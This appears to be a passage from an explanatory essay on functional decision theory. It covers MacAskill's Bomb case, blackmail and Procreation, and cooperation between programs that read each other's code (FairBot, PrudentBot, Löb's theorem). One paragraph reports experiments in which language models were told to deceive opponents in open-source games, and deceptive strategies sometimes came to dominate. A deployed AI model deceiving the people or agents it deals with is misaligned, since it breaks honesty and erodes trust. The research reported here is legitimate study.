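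Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the third argument, that agents who take one box get more of what they want. They say that parents would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from her. The philosopher Will MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that what parents should hope for depends on what their daughter will face. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope that she followed another theory. His reply shows that no theory is useful everywhere, but it doesn't explain why she should take both transparent boxes in a world where one-boxers do so well.

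### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill also devised the best-known counterexample to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box the agent would choose. If she expected the agent to take Right, she put a bomb in Left, and otherwise she put nothing there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had expected the agent to take Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

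CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends taking Left, which would kill her. The agent compares two outputs for the situation in which she sees a bomb. If *B* is the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death, the expected losses are:

Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *B*

Right: $100

This is the same comparison as in mechanical blackmail, with $100 as the price and the predictor's error rate as *e*. An agent who puts *B* at $10 million expects to lose less than a trillionth of a cent by being someone who takes Left. FDT would recommend Right only if she put *B* above $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

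MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. He adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well if someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

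A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, which matters to FDT. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Her response to the bomb played no part in the prediction, so under FDT she should pay the $100.

The note causes a similar difficulty. Commenters on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), an essay defending FDT, observed that an agent could always do the opposite of what the note predicted, so the predictor couldn't leave truthful notes every time and still be almost always right. One concluded that MacAskill had misapplied FDT and that it recommends Right under most assumptions about when notes appear.

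Both problems disappear if the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and leaves Left empty if she would take Left. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem works this way. FDT then recommends Left, but only if the agent is extremely confident that the story is true. If she puts *B* at $10 million, she must initially have thought there was less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the bomb would be there whatever she would do, perhaps because the predictor is a fraud. A real person would hardly ever be that sure, so an FDT agent would almost always pay the $100. That makes the case less alarming as a guide to how FDT agents would behave, but MacAskill can still object to what FDT recommends when the agent is sure enough.

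The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a similar case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who, according to his simulations, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg if doing so takes away less than about 99.9% of the value of waking up.

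This is Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent loses a leg instead of money and nobody receives anything. Someone who would pay the driver because FDT recommends it should also cut off her leg. If she would refuse to do that, she may be paying the driver out of gratitude or because she promised.

### One dollar, or a child

Schwarz makes the same objection with a smaller demand. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, and the agent is certain that she will never face this situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when she has already received one. He thinks she would be insane not to pay, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from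 premises the other would accept.

Lowering the price makes paying seem more obviously right, but FDT then recommends refusing in fewer cases. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer would threaten fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz's example works only if "extremely reliable" means at least that reliable.

Schwarz's advice for Twinky's dilemma, to change what the agent cares about, also works against blackmailers. A CDT agent who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit will refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. As with Twinky, this doesn't settle what someone who cares only about avoiding ruin should do.

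In Schwarz's other case, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. No predictor is involved, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, his father might have done so, and the man might not exist. He would much rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends having the child.

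Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with a child is worth 80, and never existing is worth 0. If FDT recommended remaining childless, there would be a 30% chance that he had never been born. Under FDT, remaining childless is therefore worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is less than the 80 for having a child. But he already exists, so remaining childless would give him a life worth 100. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this position have much worse lives than CDT agents.

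One of Schwarz's commenters argued that the case contradicts itself, because the man's father and grandfather had children for the same reason, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and would have remained childless. Schwarz answered that he meant the links between the generations to be only probable. The line could also have started with someone who mistakenly believed that his father followed FDT, since FDT works from the agent's beliefs.

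In mechanical blackmail, refusers lose less on average than payers if one also counts those who never receive a threat. To find a similar advantage in Procreation, one has to count people who were never born. A defender of FDT can do this consistently, but it seems a strange reason for a man who already exists to make himself miserable.

### Judging by the prior

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, accepts that FDT recommends Left in Bomb but denies that this is a mistake. He recommends judging a policy by its expected utility before the agent observes anything, using the probabilities given in the problem. By that measure, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses despite enormous odds in his favor, and then says it was irrational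 to make the bet.

MacAskill objects that an agent can't choose well by her prior beliefs alone. Suppose she once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By her prior beliefs, avocado is better, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that an updateless agent uses her prior to rank policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better than "always choose avocado". She therefore uses what she learns about sandwiches, just as an FDT agent takes her umbrella when she sees clouds.

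His answer covers the sandwich case but not Bomb. The gambler can't recover her stake, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. A closer comparison is a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet paid and can safely walk away. People disagree about whether she has any reason to pay other than honesty and her reputation, and honesty doesn't apply in Bomb because the agent has nobody left to be honest with.

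Demski's deeper complaint is that MacAskill describes only the final choice, not how agents come to face it. He thinks every decision problem should specify that procedure, and that a good theory does well under it. If MacAskill had described only a bomb and a $100 charge, with no predictor, FDT would also recommend Right. In the comments on his own post, Schwarz proposed instead comparing how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. Each test suits its proposer's view, since CDT generally does better by Schwarz's and FDT by Demski's.

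### Could the agent be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the agent in Bomb knows she will burn when she takes Left. The predictor's simulation saw the same things she sees, so she can't be sure which of the two she is, as in Treutlein's argument about XOR blackmail. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody, because the predictor will then leave the real box empty.

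The essay supports this with a case modelled on counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a coin, puts you to sleep in one of two identical rooms depending on the result, and offers you a box when you wake. The box contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take it, because it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking whether you should take it given that the coin landed tails is a mistake, because you don't know how it landed. According to the essay, MacAskill makes this mistake when he asks what the agent should do given that she is about to burn.

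This doesn't by itself justify taking Left, even if the agent cares about the real person's fate as much as her own. Suppose she expects to take Right. The simulation and the real agent then both see a bomb, so she should think she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would save the real person $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she isn't, so a CDT agent takes Right. Now suppose she expects to take Left. A real agent like her would almost never see a bomb, so she should be almost certain that she is the simulation, and a CDT agent takes Left. CDT therefore supports whichever choice she already expects to make, and she needs FDT or EDT to conclude that Left is better.

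A selfish agent has even less reason to take Left. A commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. The commenter thought this was a real problem for applying updateless decision theory to humans, because the theory ranks whole histories of the world and can't give extra weight to a history because it is good for *me*. He thought the problem mattered less for artificial agents, which need not have selfish values. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about selfishness and adds that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious agent would know that she is real.

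Moreover, the predictor needn't run a simulation. A commenter on the 2025 essay suggested that the predictor might instead analyse the agent's brain and deduce what the agent would do. The agent would then have no particular reason to suspect that she was a simulation, but FDT would still recommend Left. Another commenter agreed that FDT doesn't depend on such a suspicion, though the simulation argument may make FDT's recommendation easier to accept in some versions of Bomb.

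In 2020, Schwarz encountered a related argument from a defender of FDT, who had suggested that a person who receives a blackmail threat might be a hypothetical version of herself, and that her decision whether to pay determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

### FDT as advice on commitment

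Defenders of FDT could instead stop claiming that it is rational to take Left when the agent can see the bomb, and present the theory as advice on what to commit to. Everyone in the debate agrees that an agent who expects to meet accurate blackmailers should bind herself to refuse, if she can. She can't foresee every such case, so she might resolve always to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. If she keeps that resolution, she will act as an FDT agent would in every case it covers.

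On this reading, taking Left in Bomb is like keeping a promise to one's earlier self even when doing so is harmful. Before meeting the predictor, the agent would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to save $100, just as people accept far larger risks when they drive to the shops. She was then extraordinarily unlucky. This reading makes her choice easier to understand and doesn't require her to believe she can change the past.

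However, an agent's resolution can cause a predictor to treat her differently only if she makes it before the prediction. The predictor in Bomb is long dead and may have made the prediction before the agent adopted her resolution. In that case, a causal theorist has no reason to apply the resolution to Bomb, whereas FDT recommends Left regardless of when the prediction was made. The commitment reading therefore matches FDT only for predictions made after the resolution, unless the agent already accepts something like FDT when she decides what to commit to.

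She must also be able to keep the resolution. If she can still take Right when she sees the bomb, she has to decide whether to, and a causal theorist will tell her to break her word. If she can't, she is no longer making a choice that a theory of choice could assess.

MacAskill recommends what he calls global CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions and rules by what they cause. It implies that someone facing a blackmailer should pay, but that she should also, if she can, be the kind of person who refuses. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because a disposition that was rational to acquire can lead to an irrational act. He suspects that FDT is really a theory of which decision procedure to have. In that case, he argues, it isn't a rival to CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. He adds that the best procedure for a real agent would be a set of rough rules, since nobody can do the calculations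 that any of the three theories requires.

The table shows how the two standards lead to different results. The blackmailer in the first row wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, and burning to death counts as a loss of $10 million.

| Case | Best act, given what the agent sees | Best policy, judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay: lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 | Refuse: lose $900 on average instead of $1,000 |
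| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money: save $1,000 | Pay: lose $10,990 on average instead of $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes | Take both: get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 | Take one: get $990,010 on average instead of $11,000 |
| Bomb | Take Right: lose $100 instead of $10 million | Take Left: lose almost nothing on average instead of $100 |

Both sides can accept every figure in the table. Bentham's Bulldog holds that a decision theory should answer only the question in the middle column, and that the right-hand column concerns which dispositions are useful or how to program an artificial agent. The first point of dispute in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, from an earlier debate on LessWrong, is also whether the rational act can differ from the act of the kind of agent it is rational to be.

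Demski grants that one can evaluate acts, policies and procedures separately, but he thinks the evaluations should agree. The best procedure should select the best policy, and the best policy should select the best act. CDT fails this test because, under CDT, it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to perform the acts that result from it. MacAskill replies that evaluations of different things need not agree, and he gives the example of a utilitarian who does more good by not thinking like one.

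*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that a decision problem becomes more like a game when a predictor forecasts what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. On this view, Bomb is another form of the question of whether to pay a blackmailer, and it is unsurprising that FDT can look irrational in the unlucky branch.

But game theorists face the same disagreement. They usually analyse a blackmail game by working backwards from the end. The victim will pay once the threat is in place, so the blackmailer makes it. This method requires a strategy to still be the best one at every point the players might reach, including points they almost certainly won't. Demski describes updateless decision theory as dropping that requirement.

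## How can programs that read each other's source code cooperate?

The predictors in the cases so far are simply assumed to be accurate. Computer programs can predict each other by reading each other's source code. Game theorists study this in program games, in which each player submits a program that takes the other players' source code as input and chooses a move. The game is played once, and each player cares only about their own payoff.

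Tennenholtz (2004) gave the standard account in *Program Equilibrium*. Programs form a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

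*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of cooperation between programs that read each other's source code back to Anatol Rapoport. He argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate, because they will reach the same conclusion. In the 1980s Ken Binmore modelled players as machines that exchange descriptions of themselves before they play, though he still thought cooperation irrational. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each then described a program that cooperates with copies of itself. *Program equilibrium* (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard's 1988 article with introducing the concept.

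### Cooperating with an exact copy

Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It obtains its own text by quining, the technique that also lets FDT's equation refer to itself.

Suppose the payoffs are those of the twin dilemma. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both players submit CliqueBot, the files match and each player gets $1,000,000. If one player submits anything else, the files differ, so CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most $1,000. Neither can gain by switching, so this is a program equilibrium. The players have to submit the same file, but they don't have to be psychological twins.

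However, CliqueBot compares the programs' text, not their behaviour. If one player adds a single space, or a comment that the computer ignores, the programs no longer match, so both defect and each player gets $1,000. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adds that C++ and Python versions would also defect against each other. A player could give her program a list of acceptable partners, but she would have to think of every acceptable program in advance.

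A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever reaches a decision.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if there is one and otherwise defects. The proof must use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can also prove facts about what programs do.

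FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate too, so no opponent can exploit it as long as PA proves only truths. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show. This is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, so it seems that neither will go first and both will defect. Critch writes that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try a version of this question, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

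The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be any statement that PA can express. According to Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA can prove S.

This is surprising because the statement in quotation marks looks harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If PA could prove that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, then by Löb's theorem PA could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

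The theorem follows from a sentence that refers to its own provability. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S", and assume that PA proves "if S is provable, then S". Suppose that L is provable. Because PA can check proofs, it also proves that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of S, so by the assumption S is true. Therefore, if L is provable, then S, which is L itself. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves L. It then also proves that L is provable, and therefore proves S.

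To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The symbol □ means "PA can prove that", and the arrow means "if … then".

1. (□A → B) and (□B → A). This is just what the two programs do: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
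3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who can prove that both programs cooperate can prove it of each one.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form "if S is provable, then S is true", where S is "A and B", so Löb's theorem gives S.

PA can prove every line, so the proofs that the FairBots search for exist, and both programs cooperate. Neither program has to follow an endless chain of reasoning about the other, because the five lines are a complete proof.

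The argument establishes mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection, which also looks consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program could instead cooperate unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same proof with the two moves exchanged, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when this program meets FairBot, using versions of both that limit proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while the more trusting program cooperates and gets nothing.

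The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies only on the conditions under which each one cooperates, so two FairBots written in different programming languages will also cooperate. So will some pairs that search for proofs from different axioms.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gives up $1,000 whenever it meets CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues use a joke about a cold to argue that FairBot has no reason to return that cooperation, though some readers may see it as simple decency. The cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital but almost certainly won't, so you could describe it as cooperating with you. That doesn't give you a reason to return the favour by infecting your friends.

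PrudentBot cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets both conditions, as does another PrudentBot.

The stronger system, PA+1, is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. To prove that FairBot will defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that PA contains no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". That amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which cannot be done in PA.

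PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats a third program. If FairBot cooperates with a program, then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with it, so that program can't tell them apart by looking only for proofs about how they treat it.

The table shows what a player gets if she submits the program on the left and her opponent submits the one at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
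|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| FairBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| PrudentBot | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against all four opponents, but no program is best against every possible opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets $1,000,000 and PrudentBot gets $1,000.

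### Programs that can finish

FairBot as defined above can search for proofs of any length, so no real computer could run it. Critch's version gives up after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small, two such programs find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. His result covers any two programs that each cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other cooperates. They can have different limits, but each must allow longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

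Searching for a proof by trying every text is still hopeless in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved theorems about what their programs would do instead of running them, and verified the results with the proof-checking software Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code.

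A limit on proof length causes a further problem for PrudentBot. Its second test requires a proof that another program's search fails, and that proof may be longer than any the search checked. Moving to a stronger system, as PrudentBot did before, doesn't solve this because it needs a higher limit. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to an unsolved problem about how long a proof of consistency has to be.

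Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the opponent's program and found a way to stop the endless regress. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result. The online essay *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that this takes only a few lines of code.

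Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 5%. The first program probably runs the second, which probably runs the first again, and so on. Each call has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 calls, and about 0.6% of chains go beyond 100 calls. The last call always returns "cooperate", and every earlier call copies it, so both programs are certain to cooperate.

A player who submits DefectBot against this program gets $1,001,000 in the 5% of cases where it cooperates outright and $1,000 in the rest. Her average is $51,000, far less than the $1,000,000 she would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better reply whenever ε is below 99.9%. Critch uses more ordinary stakes, in which a defector gains one unit and the other player loses two, so cooperation is the better reply only if ε is below 50%.

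*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers how programs that simulate their opponents fare against programs that look for proofs. Löb's theorem shows why a program of one kind can cooperate with a program of the other. FairBot, which looks for proofs, cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program cooperates. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates whenever FairBot does. This means that if the simulating program's cooperation is provable, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

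Simulation works less well with three players. Each program must run two others, so each call leads to an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 further calls, and the tree of calls may grow forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method to larger groups. One remedy is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every branch of the tree can stop at the same depth. Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof. A large neural network, for example, is easy to run but very hard to prove anything about.

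### An agent that FairBot has read

These programs give FDT a concrete predictor. Suppose an agent is a program, and its opponent is a FairBot that has the agent's source code. If the agent cooperates, FairBot can prove that it will and cooperates too, so the agent gets $1,000,000. If the agent defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so the agent gets $1,000.

A CDT agent treats FairBot's move as fixed, because FairBot has already received the agent's code. As with the twin, defecting then earns the agent $1,000 more whatever FairBot does, so the agent defects. FairBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects too, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

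An agent that follows EDT asks what each move would be evidence of. If it defects, FairBot certainly defects too. If it cooperates, FairBot cooperates provided that it finds the proof. Let *r* be the chance that it does:

Cooperate: *r* × $1,000,000

Defect: $1,000

The agent cooperates if *r* is above 0.1%. An FDT agent uses the same figures but reaches them by intervening on its decision function. FairBot proves something about what this function returns, whereas an exact twin would compute the function itself. FairBot's move therefore depends on the function's output, and the FDT agent also cooperates if *r* is above 0.1%.

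This case doesn't separate FDT from EDT, and it assumes that FairBot can prove what an FDT agent will do. FDT is an equation, and someone has to supply the graph it relies on, so nobody can yet give FairBot an FDT program to read. Barasz and colleagues took inspiration from philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT, but the programs they analysed are much simpler than agents that follow those alternatives. They present their theorems as showing that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

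### Choosing which program to submit

Critch concludes that CDT is inadequate for games between programs that read each other's code, because a program benefits from its decision before making it, when its opponent reads the code and predicts what it will do. This is a fair criticism of a program that applies CDT while it runs, as the last case showed, but not of a person who uses CDT to choose which program to submit.

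She chooses her program before the opponent's program reads anything, so her choice causes its response. If she expects to face FairBot, her opponent will defect if she submits DefectBot, leaving her with $1,000, but will cooperate if she submits FairBot, which gets her $1,000,000. Under CDT, she should therefore submit FairBot, or any other program that FairBot can prove will cooperate.

If she doesn't know which program she will face, the table above shows that choosing FairBot over DefectBot gets her $1,000 less against CooperateBot and $999,000 more against FairBot or PrudentBot. She should prefer FairBot to DefectBot unless she thinks CooperateBot is more than 999 times as likely as those two together. PrudentBot is better still, since it never gets her less than DefectBot does against these opponents.

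A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between people who choose programs, so a causal decision theorist can accept this section's conclusions about which programs to write. FDT has an advantage over CDT only for the program itself, once its opponent has the code. A causal theorist can say that the programmer has simply made a useful commitment, like someone who binds herself to take one box before the predictor studies her. A defender of FDT can answer that the programmer had to submit a program that doesn't follow CDT. An agent that could rewrite its own code before the exchange would face the same choice as the programmer. The two theories still give different advice only to an agent that learns after the exchange that an opponent has read its code, when it is too late to rewrite it.

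### Too many equilibria

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate, but cooperation isn't the only stable outcome. If both players submit DefectBot, each gets $1,000. Neither can do better by switching to another program, because the other player's DefectBot defects whatever it reads, so mutual defection is also a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any way of playing the game that gives every player at least as much as she could guarantee herself while the others tried to hold her payoff down. This includes ways of playing in which players choose moves at random with fixed probabilities. All the players submit the same program, which plays its assigned part if the other files match and punishes anyone whose file differs.

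Some of these equilibria are very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself $1,000 by defecting. Suppose the shared program has the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate only 1% of the time. The first expects $10,000 and the second $1,000,990. The first player can't gain by submitting a different program, because the second player's program would then defect and leave her with at most $1,000.

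Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria for a library of eight programs that includes a bounded FairBot. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points that generate all the rest, in three separate groups. Both programs always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 11/18 of the time, or about 61%. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9.

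They also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. Every population they started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% did. This suggests that mutual defection is hard to reach by gradual selection, at least among these programs. But two strangers who each submit one program can't use this result to predict which equilibrium they will reach.

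FDT can help the players here if they reason alike. An FDT player who thinks her opponent is choosing a program by the same calculation will treat the two choices as linked, as she does with a twin, and will reject an outcome in which both submit DefectBot. CDT gives her no such reason to avoid that outcome, though it recommends submitting PrudentBot if she sees any chance of meeting a conditional cooperator. Neither theory specifies how two different players should divide the gains when each prefers a different equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem, since programs like FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems without determining what the players will agree on.

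### Language models as readers

Early attempts to put these ideas into practice went badly. In 2013, members of LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), the programs were so bad at analysing each other that the top three places went to ones that ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

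Language models can read code without proving anything about it, so *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read such programs. They showed them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it wasn't just recognising well-known strategies by their names. But predicting what a program will do against an unconditional cooperator is easier than predicting what it will do against an opponent that is also reading it.

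Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match the models could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some models only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma they drifted towards simple rules based on the opponent's past moves, such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

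When the researchers simulated competition between the three types, a population playing the prisoner's dilemma could end up dominated by either the honest type or the deceptive one. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over. These results are weak evidence about the one-shot games that matter for FDT, because repetition alone can sustain cooperation between players who can't read each other's code.

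Glass's own experiment removes both the repetition and the code. He wrote nine strategies as short documents in plain language. For each ordered pair, including each strategy with itself, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money equally or take it all. Sharing costs the giver about a fifth of what the recipient gains. Two other models judged the same 81 pairs and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them.

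Mirror won. It shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it. Selfish, which always takes, came last. A population of Selfish players would still be an equilibrium, since no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy.

When Mirror meets Mirror, its rule allows either sharing or taking. Löb's theorem resolves the same ambiguity for FairBot, but here the language model that reads the documents chose sharing. Glass accepts that this result comes from the model and not from Mirror. Players who relied on such a reader would need some other assurance that it would keep choosing to share.

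Conditional cooperators don't always cooperate with each other. Cooperation Coalition takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including unconditional sharers. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes from Cooperation Coalition. Cooperation Coalition also takes from Chivalry, although both share with Mirror.

Glass argues that his game rewards functional decision theory (FDT) over causal decision theory (CDT), because a player who applied CDT to each decision separately would always take. But in his main model, each author chooses the document that does best against the documents she expects from others. CDT can endorse that choice, and these authors also favour conditional cooperation. Glass then tried a model based on FDT, in which authors who want to maximize everyone's welfare choose a document as a group because they expect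 to reason alike. They also did best with conditional strategies, and Glass concludes that this result doesn't depend on which decision theory the authors follow.

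## Can an agent lose by out-reasoning a predictor that reads its code?

A predictor can be less clever than the agent it predicts. Someone who can't multiply long numbers can still predict that a calculator will multiply them correctly. Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent boxes, used this to build a problem in which an agent loses money because it can calculate too much. Vladimir Slepnev described it on LessWrong in 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor".

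The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The agent is a program. The predictor reads its code but lacks the computing power to run it, so she predicts its choice from a general understanding of how such a program decides. The agent knows her method and has enough computing power to work through it before choosing.

1. The agent calculates what the predictor will have done, so it knows whether box B is full.
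2. It treats the answer as settled, like the value of 6288 + 1048. Whichever act it considers, the contents of the box stay the same.
3. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, and the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't repeat the agent's calculation, but she doesn't need to. She knows that the agent will take both boxes whatever answer it gets, so she leaves box B empty.

The agent correctly calculates that the box is empty and leaves with $1,000. A less powerful agent that can't do this calculation might know only that the predictor is accurate. It would take one box and get $1,000,000.

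In a formal version, close to one of Slepnev's, the predictor searches for short proofs instead of relying on general understanding. The predictor uses the axioms of set theory, which are stronger than Peano Arithmetic (PA). The agent uses only PA but can search through much longer proofs. It looks first for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on down, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. If box B is full, the agent can prove this by working through the predictor's whole search, and so prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the most it can prove is that taking both leads to $1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way, and the predictor has a short proof that it will.

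If the agent and the predictor exchange methods, the agent takes one box. It can no longer work through her search, but set theory proves that Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound. The agent can therefore prove that her prediction will match its choice without learning what she predicted.

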